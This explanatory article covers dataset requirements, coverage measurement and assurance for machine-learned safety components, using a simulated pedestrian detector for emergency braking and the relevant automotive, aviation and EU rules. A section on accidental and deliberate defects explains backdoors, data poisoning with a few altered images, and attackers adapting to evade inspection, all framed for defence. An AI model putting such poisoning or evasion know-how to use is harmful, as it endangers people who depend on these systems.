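# Data quality and validation for machine learning in safety-critical systems

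## What a safety-critical system needs from its data

In machine learning, engineers build software from examples instead of writing rules. They collect samples of the inputs a program will receive, attach the right answer to each, and run an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match those answers. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. In such a system, the samples become part of the case for trusting the result, so engineers who build or assess it have to establish what its dataset must contain and then show that it does.

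Automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car by itself when a collision is imminent, is a familiar example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that twenty manufacturers have now fitted it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Performance is uneven, and marginal and poor grades were common in the first IIHS crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, published in October 2026. The ratings cover whole vehicles, so they do not identify whether bad data, weak sensors or weak brakes caused a low grade.

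### Examples as a specification

Traditional safety engineering starts from a written specification. ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against that specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that this assumption fails for perception, and asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quoted a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggested writing "person" instead to capture the intent. But that still leaves "person" to be specified, and nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a person looks like from a moving car at dusk.

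Training examples define what a machine-learned component should do. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the data as encoding the requirements that engineers want the model to embody. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise treats the examples as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training samples should get an answer between their labels. For example, a detector that recognises a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 40 should also do so at 30. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave this way.

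Researchers disagree about how far examples can replace a specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls a training set an inadequate substitute because it is necessarily incomplete and may not even be representative. Training cannot count as verification either, because the algorithm fits the model to the training set, so the two are almost guaranteed to agree. However, Salay and colleagues cited evidence that rules alone cannot fully define the categories people use, which also need examples. If so, machine learning may be the only way to build a function that depends on such categories.

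They proposed putting as much in writing as possible. Engineers trace a high-level requirement, such as "identify pedestrians", to a hazard, write data requirements under it, and check the collected data against them. Even partial rules help. For example, if no pedestrian is nine feet tall, software can discard any detection of one that tall.

### A pedestrian detector from collection to test

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of SMIRK, a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking. It also presents SMIRK's assurance case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs in a simulator, and its operating conditions are deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object that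 the car would hit within four seconds, the detector examines the latest camera image. If it finds a pedestrian, and further checks agree, the car brakes. SMIRK can fail dangerously by missing a pedestrian or by braking for nothing ("ghost braking"), which the driver has no chance to counteract.

The first step is to collect the data. The SMIRK team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures. In 560 of these, the figure crosses the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moves along the road. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes and other shapes that should not trigger braking. A manufacturer would also have to record data on real streets.

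The next step is to label each pedestrian with a bounding box, a rectangle around the person. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script turns them into a box. On real footage, people draw the boxes. Under SMIRK's requirements, each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would.

Engineers may enlarge the dataset by augmentation, which derives new samples from existing ones. For instance, they may change an image's brightness or colour so that the model depends less on the lighting. Borg and colleagues also included images with no pedestrian, just under 2% of their development data, to reduce false alarms.

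Engineers split the data into three sets by use. They train the model on the training set, then tune it and choose between models on the development set. Many papers call the development set the validation set, but in safety engineering validation means showing that something suits its intended use. Engineers hold back the test set until they evaluate the finished model. The SMIRK team divided its data by human figure, so that the child, the construction worker and the woman in business clothes appeared only in the final test set. The developers used two other figures for their own interim tests. They kept all frames from a video sequence together in either the training set or the development set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

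The team then trained YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object-detection network, and used 27,843 development images to set the confidence threshold above which the network reports a pedestrian. Engineers who had not helped build the model ran the final test. When results fall short, the team goes back to collect, relabel or augment data.

### Four properties of a dataset

Ashmore and colleagues named four properties that a dataset for such a system should have: it should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

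A dataset is relevant if it matches the behaviour wanted in the intended operating conditions. German road signs are not relevant to a system for British roads. Suppose a manufacturer trains the detector on pictures from a low camera in a saloon car, then uses it with a camera mounted high in a delivery van. The detector may miss people because they look different from above, even if every label is correct.

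Completeness is how well the samples cover the conditions the model will face, including combinations of features. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, gives an example of incomplete data in which detection algorithms miss a skateboarder who moves faster than the walkers in the training data. SMIRK's pedestrians move at up to 4 metres per second, about 14 km/h, and its stated operating conditions exclude anyone much faster, which would be hard to defend on a public road.

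Ashmore and colleagues also distinguish inputs by their source. An input may come from ordinary operation, such as an image taken with a fly on the lens, from a failure elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens, or from an attacker, who may craft an input that neither of the other sources would produce. A dataset can cover one of these sources completely and still have no examples from the others.

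Balance concerns the proportions of different cases in the dataset, regardless of how common they are in the real world. Learning algorithms tend to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. A detector trained on thousands of adults and a handful of children can therefore score well on average while missing children. The simulator used for SMIRK had only one child, a boy, among its eight figures, and its only road worker was a man.

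Accuracy covers sensors, software and labels. If annotators disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the detector learns an inconsistent rule and may brake late. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, the perception system had switched its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking. They do not attribute the switching to labels, but the crash shows that inconsistent classification can be dangerous.

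### The eleven open problems of 2019

For each property, Ashmore and colleagues listed problems that no available method solved. The table restates these problems in plain words, with an example for the detector.

| Code | Property | Open problem | In the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM01 | Relevant | Detecting backdoors: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen feature is present | People wearing a certain badge become invisible to it |
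| DM02 | Relevant | Showing that synthetic data fit the real operating conditions | Rendered walkers stand in for real ones |
| DM03 | Relevant | Finding and correcting data leakage, such as clues the model will lack in use | A watermark appears only on images with pedestrians |
| DM04 | Complete | Measuring how much of the operating conditions the data represent | No figure exists for the share of street scenes covered |
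| DM05 | Complete | Obtaining samples of what the model receives when another part fails | Images through a cracked lens |
| DM06 | Complete | Measuring how well the data cover inputs an attacker might craft | Clothing with a pattern that defeats detection |
| DM07 | Balanced | Finding small, isolated groups of cases, especially within a class | Wheelchair users among thousands of walkers |
| DM08 | Balanced | Understanding how uneven features affect the model | The effect of having few children in the data |
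| DM09 | Balanced | Correcting for uneven features | Whether repeating the same few children helps |
| DM10 | Accurate | Keeping many collectors and annotators consistent | Two people label the same cyclist differently |
| DM11 | Accurate | Verifying that a complex simulation is accurate | Whether simulated glare behaves like real glare |

Only DM08 concerns the core process of learning a model. Ashmore and colleagues suggested that accuracy in particular was neglected partly because researchers mostly used the same ready-made datasets, so few of them had to think about collection and curation. The version that *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted still included all eleven problems. In it, Ashmore and colleagues noted new work on detecting backdoors but left that problem open.

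The list is now a historical document, but the National Academies' report shows that several of its items were still unsolved in 2025. The report's research agenda opens with a call for better tools to specify data requirements and to collect data that meet them. Its open questions include whether anyone can identify the dimensions along which a dataset varies too little, or estimate how many kinds of object are missing from it, which restate DM04. The report also finds that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events, the subject of DM07 to DM09. The agenda calls for tools for high-quality annotation, which bears on DM10, and for ways to prevent models from learning accidental correlations, a problem related to the leakage in DM03. The report also lists the shift from simulated to real data as a cause of failure, so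 DM02 is still a problem too.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) works through a case under newer automotive guidance, which treats a dataset as a safety-critical artefact with version control and traceable requirements. The National Academies' agenda lists ten research gaps without naming backdoors, poisoned data or the accuracy of simulators. These omissions don't mean the problems are solved, since the same report describes deliberate attacks as a risk.

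### Accidental and deliberate defects

Most of the eleven problems describe accidents, such as unintentionally leaving out the skateboarder, but DM01 and DM06 involve someone who wants the system to fail. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction between unpredictable accidents and carefully crafted threats. A backdoored model behaves correctly in almost every situation, but misbehaves when its trigger, a feature the attacker chose, is present. An attacker can create one through data poisoning, by slipping a few altered images into a dataset that others will later use for training.

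Inspecting a random sample of images can reveal common labelling errors but may miss a small number of deliberate alterations. Suppose annotators have mislabelled 1% of a million images at random. An inspector who examines 300 randomly chosen images has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. Now suppose the labels are clean except for 50 images that an attacker has altered. A sample of 300 has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. The inspector would need to examine nearly 60,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise the alteration on sight.

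Unlike random errors, an attacker who knows how data is checked can adapt to evade the check. If software flags images whose labels disagree with those of similar images, the attacker can choose alterations that leave the labels plausible. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to test backdoor detectors in an adaptive competition, with people playing both attackers and auditors.

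Safety work often intentionally leaves out attackers. Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, and excludes deliberate attacks. Although their assurance case is unusually complete, it offers no evidence about dataset poisoning.

### What a criterion of progress must state

A usable criterion is specific enough to check, unlike "better coverage" or "improved backdoor detection". It states the quantity measured, the data and the adversary it is measured against, and the result that would suffice. If there is no adversary, the criterion should state that.

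One of SMIRK's requirements nearly has this form. The detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians who are within 50 metres and whom the car would hit within four seconds. The quantity and the limit are explicit, the data are simulated images from the stated operating conditions, and there is no adversary. The basis for the limit is less satisfying. The team took the related target of 93% accuracy from an example in published assurance guidance, then checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests.

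The effect of a 7% miss rate also depends on how the misses are distributed. If each frame is missed independently, the chance of missing someone in five consecutive frames is 0.07⁵, or about two in a million. If the misses all fall on the same people, about one pedestrian in fourteen is never detected. The SMIRK team added a separate requirement that limits how often misses may cluster within runs of five images.

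To test whether a method can detect hidden defects, researchers need cases where they already know whether a defect is present. Hendrycks and colleagues propose implanting hidden functions in models to see whether detection methods find them. DM01 could then require a method to find a preset share of implanted backdoors, at a fixed false-alarm rate, when the attackers have studied the method. A method that meets this criterion could still miss kinds of backdoor that nobody thought to implant.

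What counts as a sufficient result should depend on the harm at stake, not on what current methods achieve. The National Academies outline one possible approach, in which a benchmark would divide the task into scenarios, state how severe the harm could be in each, and require the risk to stay below a set tolerance even as the mix of scenarios changes. This approach is limited for coverage, because developers cannot confirm through testing before deployment that their data include every important kind of variation. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only relative to a written list of conditions.

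## Turning hazards into dataset requirements

Engineers determine which conditions a dataset must cover by starting from the ways the system can hurt people. They name a hazard, write a safety requirement for the whole system, derive a requirement for the model and then requirements for the dataset, and collect evidence that the dataset meets them. Each step refers to the one before it, so an assessor can trace any dataset requirement back to the injury it should prevent.

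### From a hazard to a number

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the situation arises) and by controllability (how easily the driver can avoid harm). Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but almost uncontrollable.

These ratings can exclude a perception failure from the safety work. Under ISO 26262, a life-threatening hazard that is rare and easy for drivers to control is graded QM ("quality management"), which brings no safety requirements. In a hands-off driving example, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) graded unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same event was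 still a hazard that could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. Engineers who stop at the QM grade may never write safety requirements for the component's data, so the analysis of a pedestrian detector should use both standards.

SMIRK's system requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team wrote a model requirement for each half of that condition: recognise pedestrians the car would hit within four seconds, and reject input that does not resemble the training data.

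Simple physics turns such statements into distances. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. It needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², and about 47 metres if a slippery road limits it to 4 m/s². The detector therefore has to work at distances up to about 80 metres, and a miss within 50 metres may leave no time for another detection attempt. SMIRK's requirements use the same two distances, applying the 93% accuracy target within 80 metres and the 7% limit on misses within 50.

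The table extends the procedure to a car on public roads, with illustrative figures.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits someone who steps out from behind a parked van at night |
| System requirement | The car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian |
| Model requirement | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, in every combination of light, occlusion and distance band |
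| Dataset requirement | The test set has at least 66 different pedestrians in each of 24 combinations: four light conditions, three levels of occlusion (under 30%, 30–70% and 70–90% hidden) and two distances (10–30 and 30–50 metres). Annotators overlook at most 1% of pedestrians |
| Evidence | Counts for each combination, a second labelling of a sample by other people, a log of how the team collected the data, and a written reason for every gap |

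An example in the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses four light conditions: sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights and urban street lighting.

The minimum of 66 pedestrians per combination follows from the 7% limit. A detector that misses 7% of pedestrians has just under a 5% chance of missing at most one of 66. If the detector being tested misses no more than one, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate in that combination is below 7%. The 24 combinations need 1,584 pedestrians in total. They have to be different people, because 66 consecutive frames of one person are less than seven seconds of video at ten frames per second.

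The 7% limit on the miss rate also determines how many label errors are acceptable. Suppose the test images show 1,000 pedestrians and annotators overlook 20 of them, mostly people who are hard to see. If the detector misses the same 20, the test does not count those misses. The measured miss rate might then be 6% on the other 980, when the true rate is 7.9%. If annotators overlook only 10 and the measured rate is still 6%, the true rate is 6.9%, which is within the limit.

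Practitioners often lack numbers like these. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked on critical machine-learning systems, mostly for vehicles and telecommunications. One asked how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain or snow. Another had a requirement to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Six of the ten said that requirements on data variety and criteria for completeness were missing.

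### Counts without content

A dataset requirement can easily specify a number that has no connection to a hazard. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, contains three sample requirements that show this problem. One calls for at least 10,000 training and development images, all annotated. In the worked tests, a set of 11,000 fully annotated images passes, a set of 9,000 fails, and a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated also fails.

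This check would catch a real fault, since 1,500 images had skipped annotation. But 11,000 annotated images of an empty motorway at noon would also pass, and at ten frames per second that is about 18 minutes of driving. The case study has reviewers confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operating conditions, but includes no calculation to support the number. Another sample requirement sets a minimum of 2,200 frames for the real-world test set, which is less than four minutes at the same rate.

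The third requirement is that pedestrians in the dataset be no more than 70% hidden. This limit might exclude people whom annotators cannot label reliably, but it also excludes a child whose head and shoulders show above a car bonnet, which is the kind of case that emergency braking is for. The requirement also sets no minimum, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would pass.

The Qualcomm engineers present these examples to demonstrate test methods, not as a complete specification. They also suggest that experts guess at likely errors, such as mistaking shadows for obstacles, and create scenes to test for them. Still, an assessor could not trace the 10,000 images back to a hazard.

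### Guidewords for finding what is missing

Tracing requirements backwards checks only the ones already written. To find missing requirements, engineers can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applying guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement to ask how the data could deviate from it. SMIRK's dataset requirements are a good subject for a HAZOP because the team published them with the data settings.

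One of these requirements is that the data show pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Applying the guideword "no" means asking whether any pace has no images at all. In the scripts that generated the data, pedestrians move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so none stands still. Borg and colleagues considered the requirement met because the bounding boxes varied in shape, which suggests walking and running but is no evidence of standing. Yet they had noted that some detection systems have difficulty with stationary pedestrians. The car did brake in time for stationary figures in three later driving tests, so the detector may cope with them. The specification lacks a minimum number of stationary people at each distance.

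"Less" shows that the requirement for "different levels of occlusion" doesn't specify a quantity. The team counted a pedestrian as occluded when the bounding box touched the edge of the image. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 images in the final test set, about 0.5%, met this definition. No pedestrian was hidden behind an object, because SMIRK's operating conditions exclude all objects other than the pedestrian. A version for public roads would need a minimum number of images of pedestrians behind cars, hedges and other people.

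Labels can be wrong when the dataset requirements lack a rule for body parts that are barely visible. In one pedestrian dataset, each box had to contain the whole pedestrian, and in one test image a single pixel below the visible arm had probably made the labelled box much taller. The detector drew a smaller box around the part that a human would notice, and the test scored this as a false alarm.

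Guideword analysis is laborious, and its results depend on which experts take part. It also produces questions that engineers still have to turn into numerical requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* therefore combines it with three other methods. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the data faults that could cause it, while failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from each possible data fault. System-theoretic process analysis looks for hazards in the interactions between parts that all work as designed.

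### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, organises this work into a lifecycle. Engineers write the dataset requirements, design the dataset, and collect and label the data. They then verify the dataset against the requirements, validate it for its intended use, and maintain it as roads, vehicles and the model change. They do safety analyses during the first three phases and add a requirement to address any gap they find.

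The specification also lists nine safety properties from which engineers derive further requirements. The table paraphrases each property and gives an example of how a dataset for the pedestrian detector could fail on it.

| Property | What engineers should show | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels stay within stated error limits | Boxes cut off people's legs |
| Completeness | The data include every required condition and field | There are no night images |
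| Correctness | The data match the real thing they stand for | Simulated rain does not look like rain |
| Independence | No information leaks between datasets | Frames of one crossing are in both the training and test sets |
| Integrity | Storage and processing have not damaged the data | Compression erases distant pedestrians |
| Representativeness | The mix of data suits the intended use | Nearly all images come from one city |
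| Temporality | The data are still current | Old footage has no electric scooters |
| Traceability | Engineers can reconstruct the origin and use of the data | Nobody knows which camera took an image |
| Verifiability | Someone else can check the requirement objectively | The requirement is "varied weather" |

The Qualcomm engineers looked for published evidence of each property in KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used driving datasets. They found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability for all three, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. A team that uses one of these datasets therefore has to supply the missing evidence.

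AMLAS addresses similar issues but is built around an argument that an assessor can examine. In its data stage, the third of six, engineers first set requirements for the four properties that Ashmore and colleagues named. They then write a justification report explaining why data that meet these requirements would be enough to build a safe model. Having to defend the 10,000-image rule in this report would expose its weakness.

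Next, the team generates separate development, internal test and final test data, and logs its decisions. The people who gather the final test data try to break the model with realistic but difficult cases, and keep the details from the developers. Finally, the team checks each dataset against the requirements and justifies any gap in writing. Some gaps are unavoidable. For example, nobody can safely film a young child running in front of a fast car. Simulated footage may fill such a gap, but the simulator needs its own validation, which ISO/PAS 34506 and UN Regulation 185 address.

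### SMIRK's requirements and results

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK from start to finish. They wrote 20 dataset requirements, with seven each for relevance and completeness and three each for balance and accuracy. A matrix links them to the model requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the documents and added two missing system requirements, one to recognise pedestrians of any size and one to recognise them whatever their appearance.

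Two model requirements, processing speed and the limit on repeated misses within five consecutive images, have no dataset requirement linked to them. The omission is reasonable for processing speed but harder to defend for the limit on misses, because engineers can only test that limit on data that contain unbroken sequences.

In the final test, SMIRK missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, against a limit of 7%. False alarms within 80 metres occurred in 0.015% of images, against a limit of 0.1%. Borg and colleagues concluded that the model met all its requirements. However, it performed much worse on some groups of pedestrians than overall. It missed 226 of the 1,031 pedestrians at the edge of the image, or 22%.

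A second weakness came from a safety measure. SMIRK passes each detection to an anomaly detector, a separate network that rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones. Within 80 metres, this check cut false alarms from 330 to 23. But it also rejected correct detections of people, and the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

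Most of these people were the same man, the construction worker. He and the businesswoman each appeared in about 69,000 test images. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed him 54 times and her 74 times. With it, SMIRK missed him 2,600 times and her 87 times. Work clothing probably looked anomalous because the three figures in the development data wore casual or business clothes.

SMIRK's requirements called for all types of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The dataset as a whole met this requirement, but the training set did not, even though each of the three datasets should satisfy the requirements under AMLAS. The team had only eight human figures, so it could not include every type of pedestrian in the training set and still keep separate figures for testing.

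The team also ran 25 simulated driving scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. No improvement to the dataset would have prevented that collision. AMLAS states more generally that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements.

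### What authorities require

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in treating data as part of certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. It named learning assurance as a building block of trustworthy AI in its first AI roadmap, then set out a first group of objectives for it in *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. These objectives address both errors made in developing a learned component and datasets that are biased, incomplete or unrepresentative. Applicants must define the operating conditions of the learned component itself. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition then guides how they select, collect and prepare the data.

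EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the notice covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them, and that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the specifications to each branch of aviation. EASA (2026) also published a proposed third issue of its guidance on 3 June 2026. In it, EASA advises other aviation authorities to ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets and whether the data are representative, and to scale the effort to the risk.

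Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets the main data requirements for high-risk systems. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also consider the places and settings in which people will use the system, look for gaps in the data, and plan how to fill them.

The EU has postponed these obligations. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components used to manage road traffic or electricity supply. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

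Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or ships, which have their own approval laws. The EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 sets out this obligation for aviation, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response. Article 10 therefore does not directly cover a pedestrian detector in a car, but it could cover a similar detector that controls traffic signals.

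European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18284, a standard on dataset quality and governance that would give providers a more specific way to meet Article 10. Because it is still a draft, following it does not yet give a provider any presumption of compliance. An existing technical report offers quality criteria for training, validation and testing datasets, according to iTeh's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*.

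The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and labelled their data, how they kept test data separate, and how well the data represent the intended patients. Separate final guidance lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for planned changes to a model, and covers the data they would use to retrain it. AMLAS illustrates why representation matters with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, where men made up 93.6% of the patients in the data. An explicit requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the imbalance before training.

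None of these authorities sets a minimum number of nighttime pedestrians or patients of each sex for a dataset, so developers have to derive and justify these numbers themselves.

### Whether following the process shows safety

Critics object that a developer can complete every document and still build a dangerous system. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but takes a "completely process oriented approach" to software. Five of the ten interviewees said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models.

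SMIRK supports the objection. Its written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the table of test results uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but failed the requirement as written. The published safety case still contains this discrepancy, even though the project had formal inspections, a traceability matrix and independent testers.

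An outsider can find this discrepancy only because the team published the requirement, the test limit and the result. If a manufacturer reports only that its detector passed, nobody else can check the claim.

Assessors can also look for reasons why a claim might be false. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers write counterarguments into the safety case and must either refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, one such counterargument would be that the anomaly detector rejects people in work clothes, and the test results would have confirmed it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias is still a problem, since the people who write the counterarguments may want the case to succeed. Even when good records make a safety claim checkable,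 someone with an interest in finding faults still has to check it.

A fair test of the procedure is whether different people who follow it reach the same verdict. Organisers could give five independent teams the same hazard and operating conditions, and have each derive dataset requirements without seeing any data. They would then apply each team's requirements to the same 40 datasets, of which 20 are sound and 20 have a known deficiency, such as no stationary pedestrians, too few hidden pedestrians or too many missing labels. The test would not include deliberate attacks on the data. A reasonable target is for each team's requirements to reject at least 18 of the deficient datasets and accept at least 18 of the sound ones. The target for sound datasets is needed because teams that rejected everything would agree perfectly. Some of the deficiencies should come from real accidents and recalls,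 since teams that have read the same guidance may all overlook the same things.

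## Checking that the data cover the operating conditions and the rare cases

Once the dataset requirements are written, engineers have to measure how well the data meet them across the operating conditions. They first need to decide which inputs the measurement should cover.

### Four input spaces

Ashmore and colleagues define four domains of inputs. The input domain is everything the model can accept. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, it contains 256⁶⁵⁵³⁶ images, nearly all of which look like static. The operational domain is the tiny part of the input domain that the model can be expected to receive in use. The failure domain contains inputs caused by failures elsewhere in the system, and the adversarial domain contains inputs from attackers. The data need not cover the whole input domain, so engineers assess coverage of the other three separately.

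For the failure domain, the team works from the system's design to list every fault that could alter the image, such as a cracked lens, water behind the glass or a camera knocked out of line. They then check whether anything stops the altered image before it reaches the model. If the system discards images from a camera that fails its built-in test, the model needs no examples of that fault. For each remaining fault, the team needs sample images and must decide how the model should respond. The detector should probably still find a pedestrian through a small crack, but if the crack hides half the road, the detector should reject the image.

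A team can fit a cracked lens to a test car, but many faults are too expensive or dangerous to reproduce. Engineers then have to imitate the fault by altering images taken without it. Ashmore and colleagues knew of no verifiable way to do this, so they listed the problem as DM05. For example, a crack drawn onto a daytime image may lack the glare that a real crack causes under headlights, and engineers would discover this only by comparing the image with ones taken through real damaged lenses.

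For the adversarial domain, teams try known attacks and send malformed values, such as "not a number" where the software expects a brightness. These checks cover only attacks that someone has already thought of, so DM06 is also open.

### Counting conditions and combinations

The simplest measure of coverage of the operational domain is a count for each condition, such as the number of different pedestrians shown at dusk or in rain. However, accidents often involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against its background. A dataset can include many white trucks and many bright skies without showing a white truck against a bright sky.

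Kuhn and colleagues also explain why the usual measure of software testing does not help with neural networks. Testers of life-critical aviation software must show that they have exercised the conditions and decisions in its code. A neural network has no comparable decisions, so testers have to look at combinations of input values instead.

To measure combinatorial coverage, engineers list the conditions, divide each into a few values, remove impossible combinations, and check which of the rest appear in the data. Suppose the pedestrian detector has six conditions with four values each: light, weather, distance, occlusion, road type and pedestrian movement. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 full combinations. There are 15 ways to choose two conditions, each with 16 pairs of values, for a total of 240 pairs. There are 20 ways to choose three conditions, each with 64 triples of values, for a total of 1,280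 triples.

One image shows 15 pairs and 20 triples at once, so a few well-chosen images can cover all of them.

| What the data must show | Number of items | Images that can suffice | Full combinations left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 24 | 4 | 4,092 (99.9%) |
| Every pair of values | 240 | 25 | 4,071 (99.4%) |
| Every triple of values | 1,280 | 64 | 4,032 (98.4%) |
| Every full combination | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

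A team can report 100% pair coverage even when its data lack 99% of the full combinations of conditions. One of the missing combinations might be a half-hidden person running across an unlit country road in the rain.

Recorded driving covers the combinations in the table much more slowly than chosen images do. If the six conditions are independent and the rarest value of each appears in 5% of scenes, a given pair of rare values appears in one scene in 400, a given triple in one in 8,000, and all six in one in 64 million.

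The coverage percentage also depends on the definition of coverage. In *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, Simos, Kleine and colleagues define simple coverage as the share of combinations of variables for which every valid set of values appears. Suppose the data lack one pair of values for each of the 15 pairs of conditions. They contain 225 of the 240 pairs of values, or 94%, but their simple coverage is zero. An assessor given a coverage figure should ask whether it is simple coverage or the share of value combinations present in the data.

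A useful dataset requirement sets a minimum count above one for each combination of operating conditions, because a model learns from repetition and one image of a combination may not affect it at all. In conventional software, by contrast, a single test can expose a fault. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* recommends measuring coverage during training, because even very large datasets can have gaps and engineers can use the missing combinations to decide which samples to add.

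Engineers can also compare two datasets. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of difference based on the combinations of values that one dataset contains and the other lacks, and used it to predict how a model trained on one dataset would perform on another. For example, if images from a new city contain 230 pairs of values and 23 of these never occur in the training set, the difference is 10%, and the engineers know which 23 pairs to collect images of before they sell the car there.

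In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial coverage to choose data. This produced harder test sets, training sets that made models more robust, and useful samples for adapting a model to a new domain. The method doesn't require access to the model, so a company that only supplies data can use it. But the demonstration used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, which vary far less than street scenes.

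### Empty regions and thinly covered states

Some conditions, such as distance and speed, are continuous. Engineers can treat each sample as a point with these measurements as coordinates and search for the largest box that contains no points. In SMIRK's data, this search would return the box of speeds below 1 metre per second, where the stationary pedestrians should be. It would miss this gap if the engineers had started the speed axis at 1 metre per second. Ashmore and colleagues add that when an input during operation falls near the middle of a large empty box, the system should detect that the model has no training data there.

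For conditions with discrete values, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a search for "maximum uncovered patterns". A pattern fixes the values of some conditions and leaves the others open. With six conditions of four values each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 patterns, since each condition can take one of four values or stay open. The search starts with every condition open and fixes one at a time. If too few samples match "fog on unlit roads", every narrower pattern that includes fog and unlit roads also has too few, so the search skips those and reports the broad pattern as a single finding instead of listing the 256 combinations it covers.

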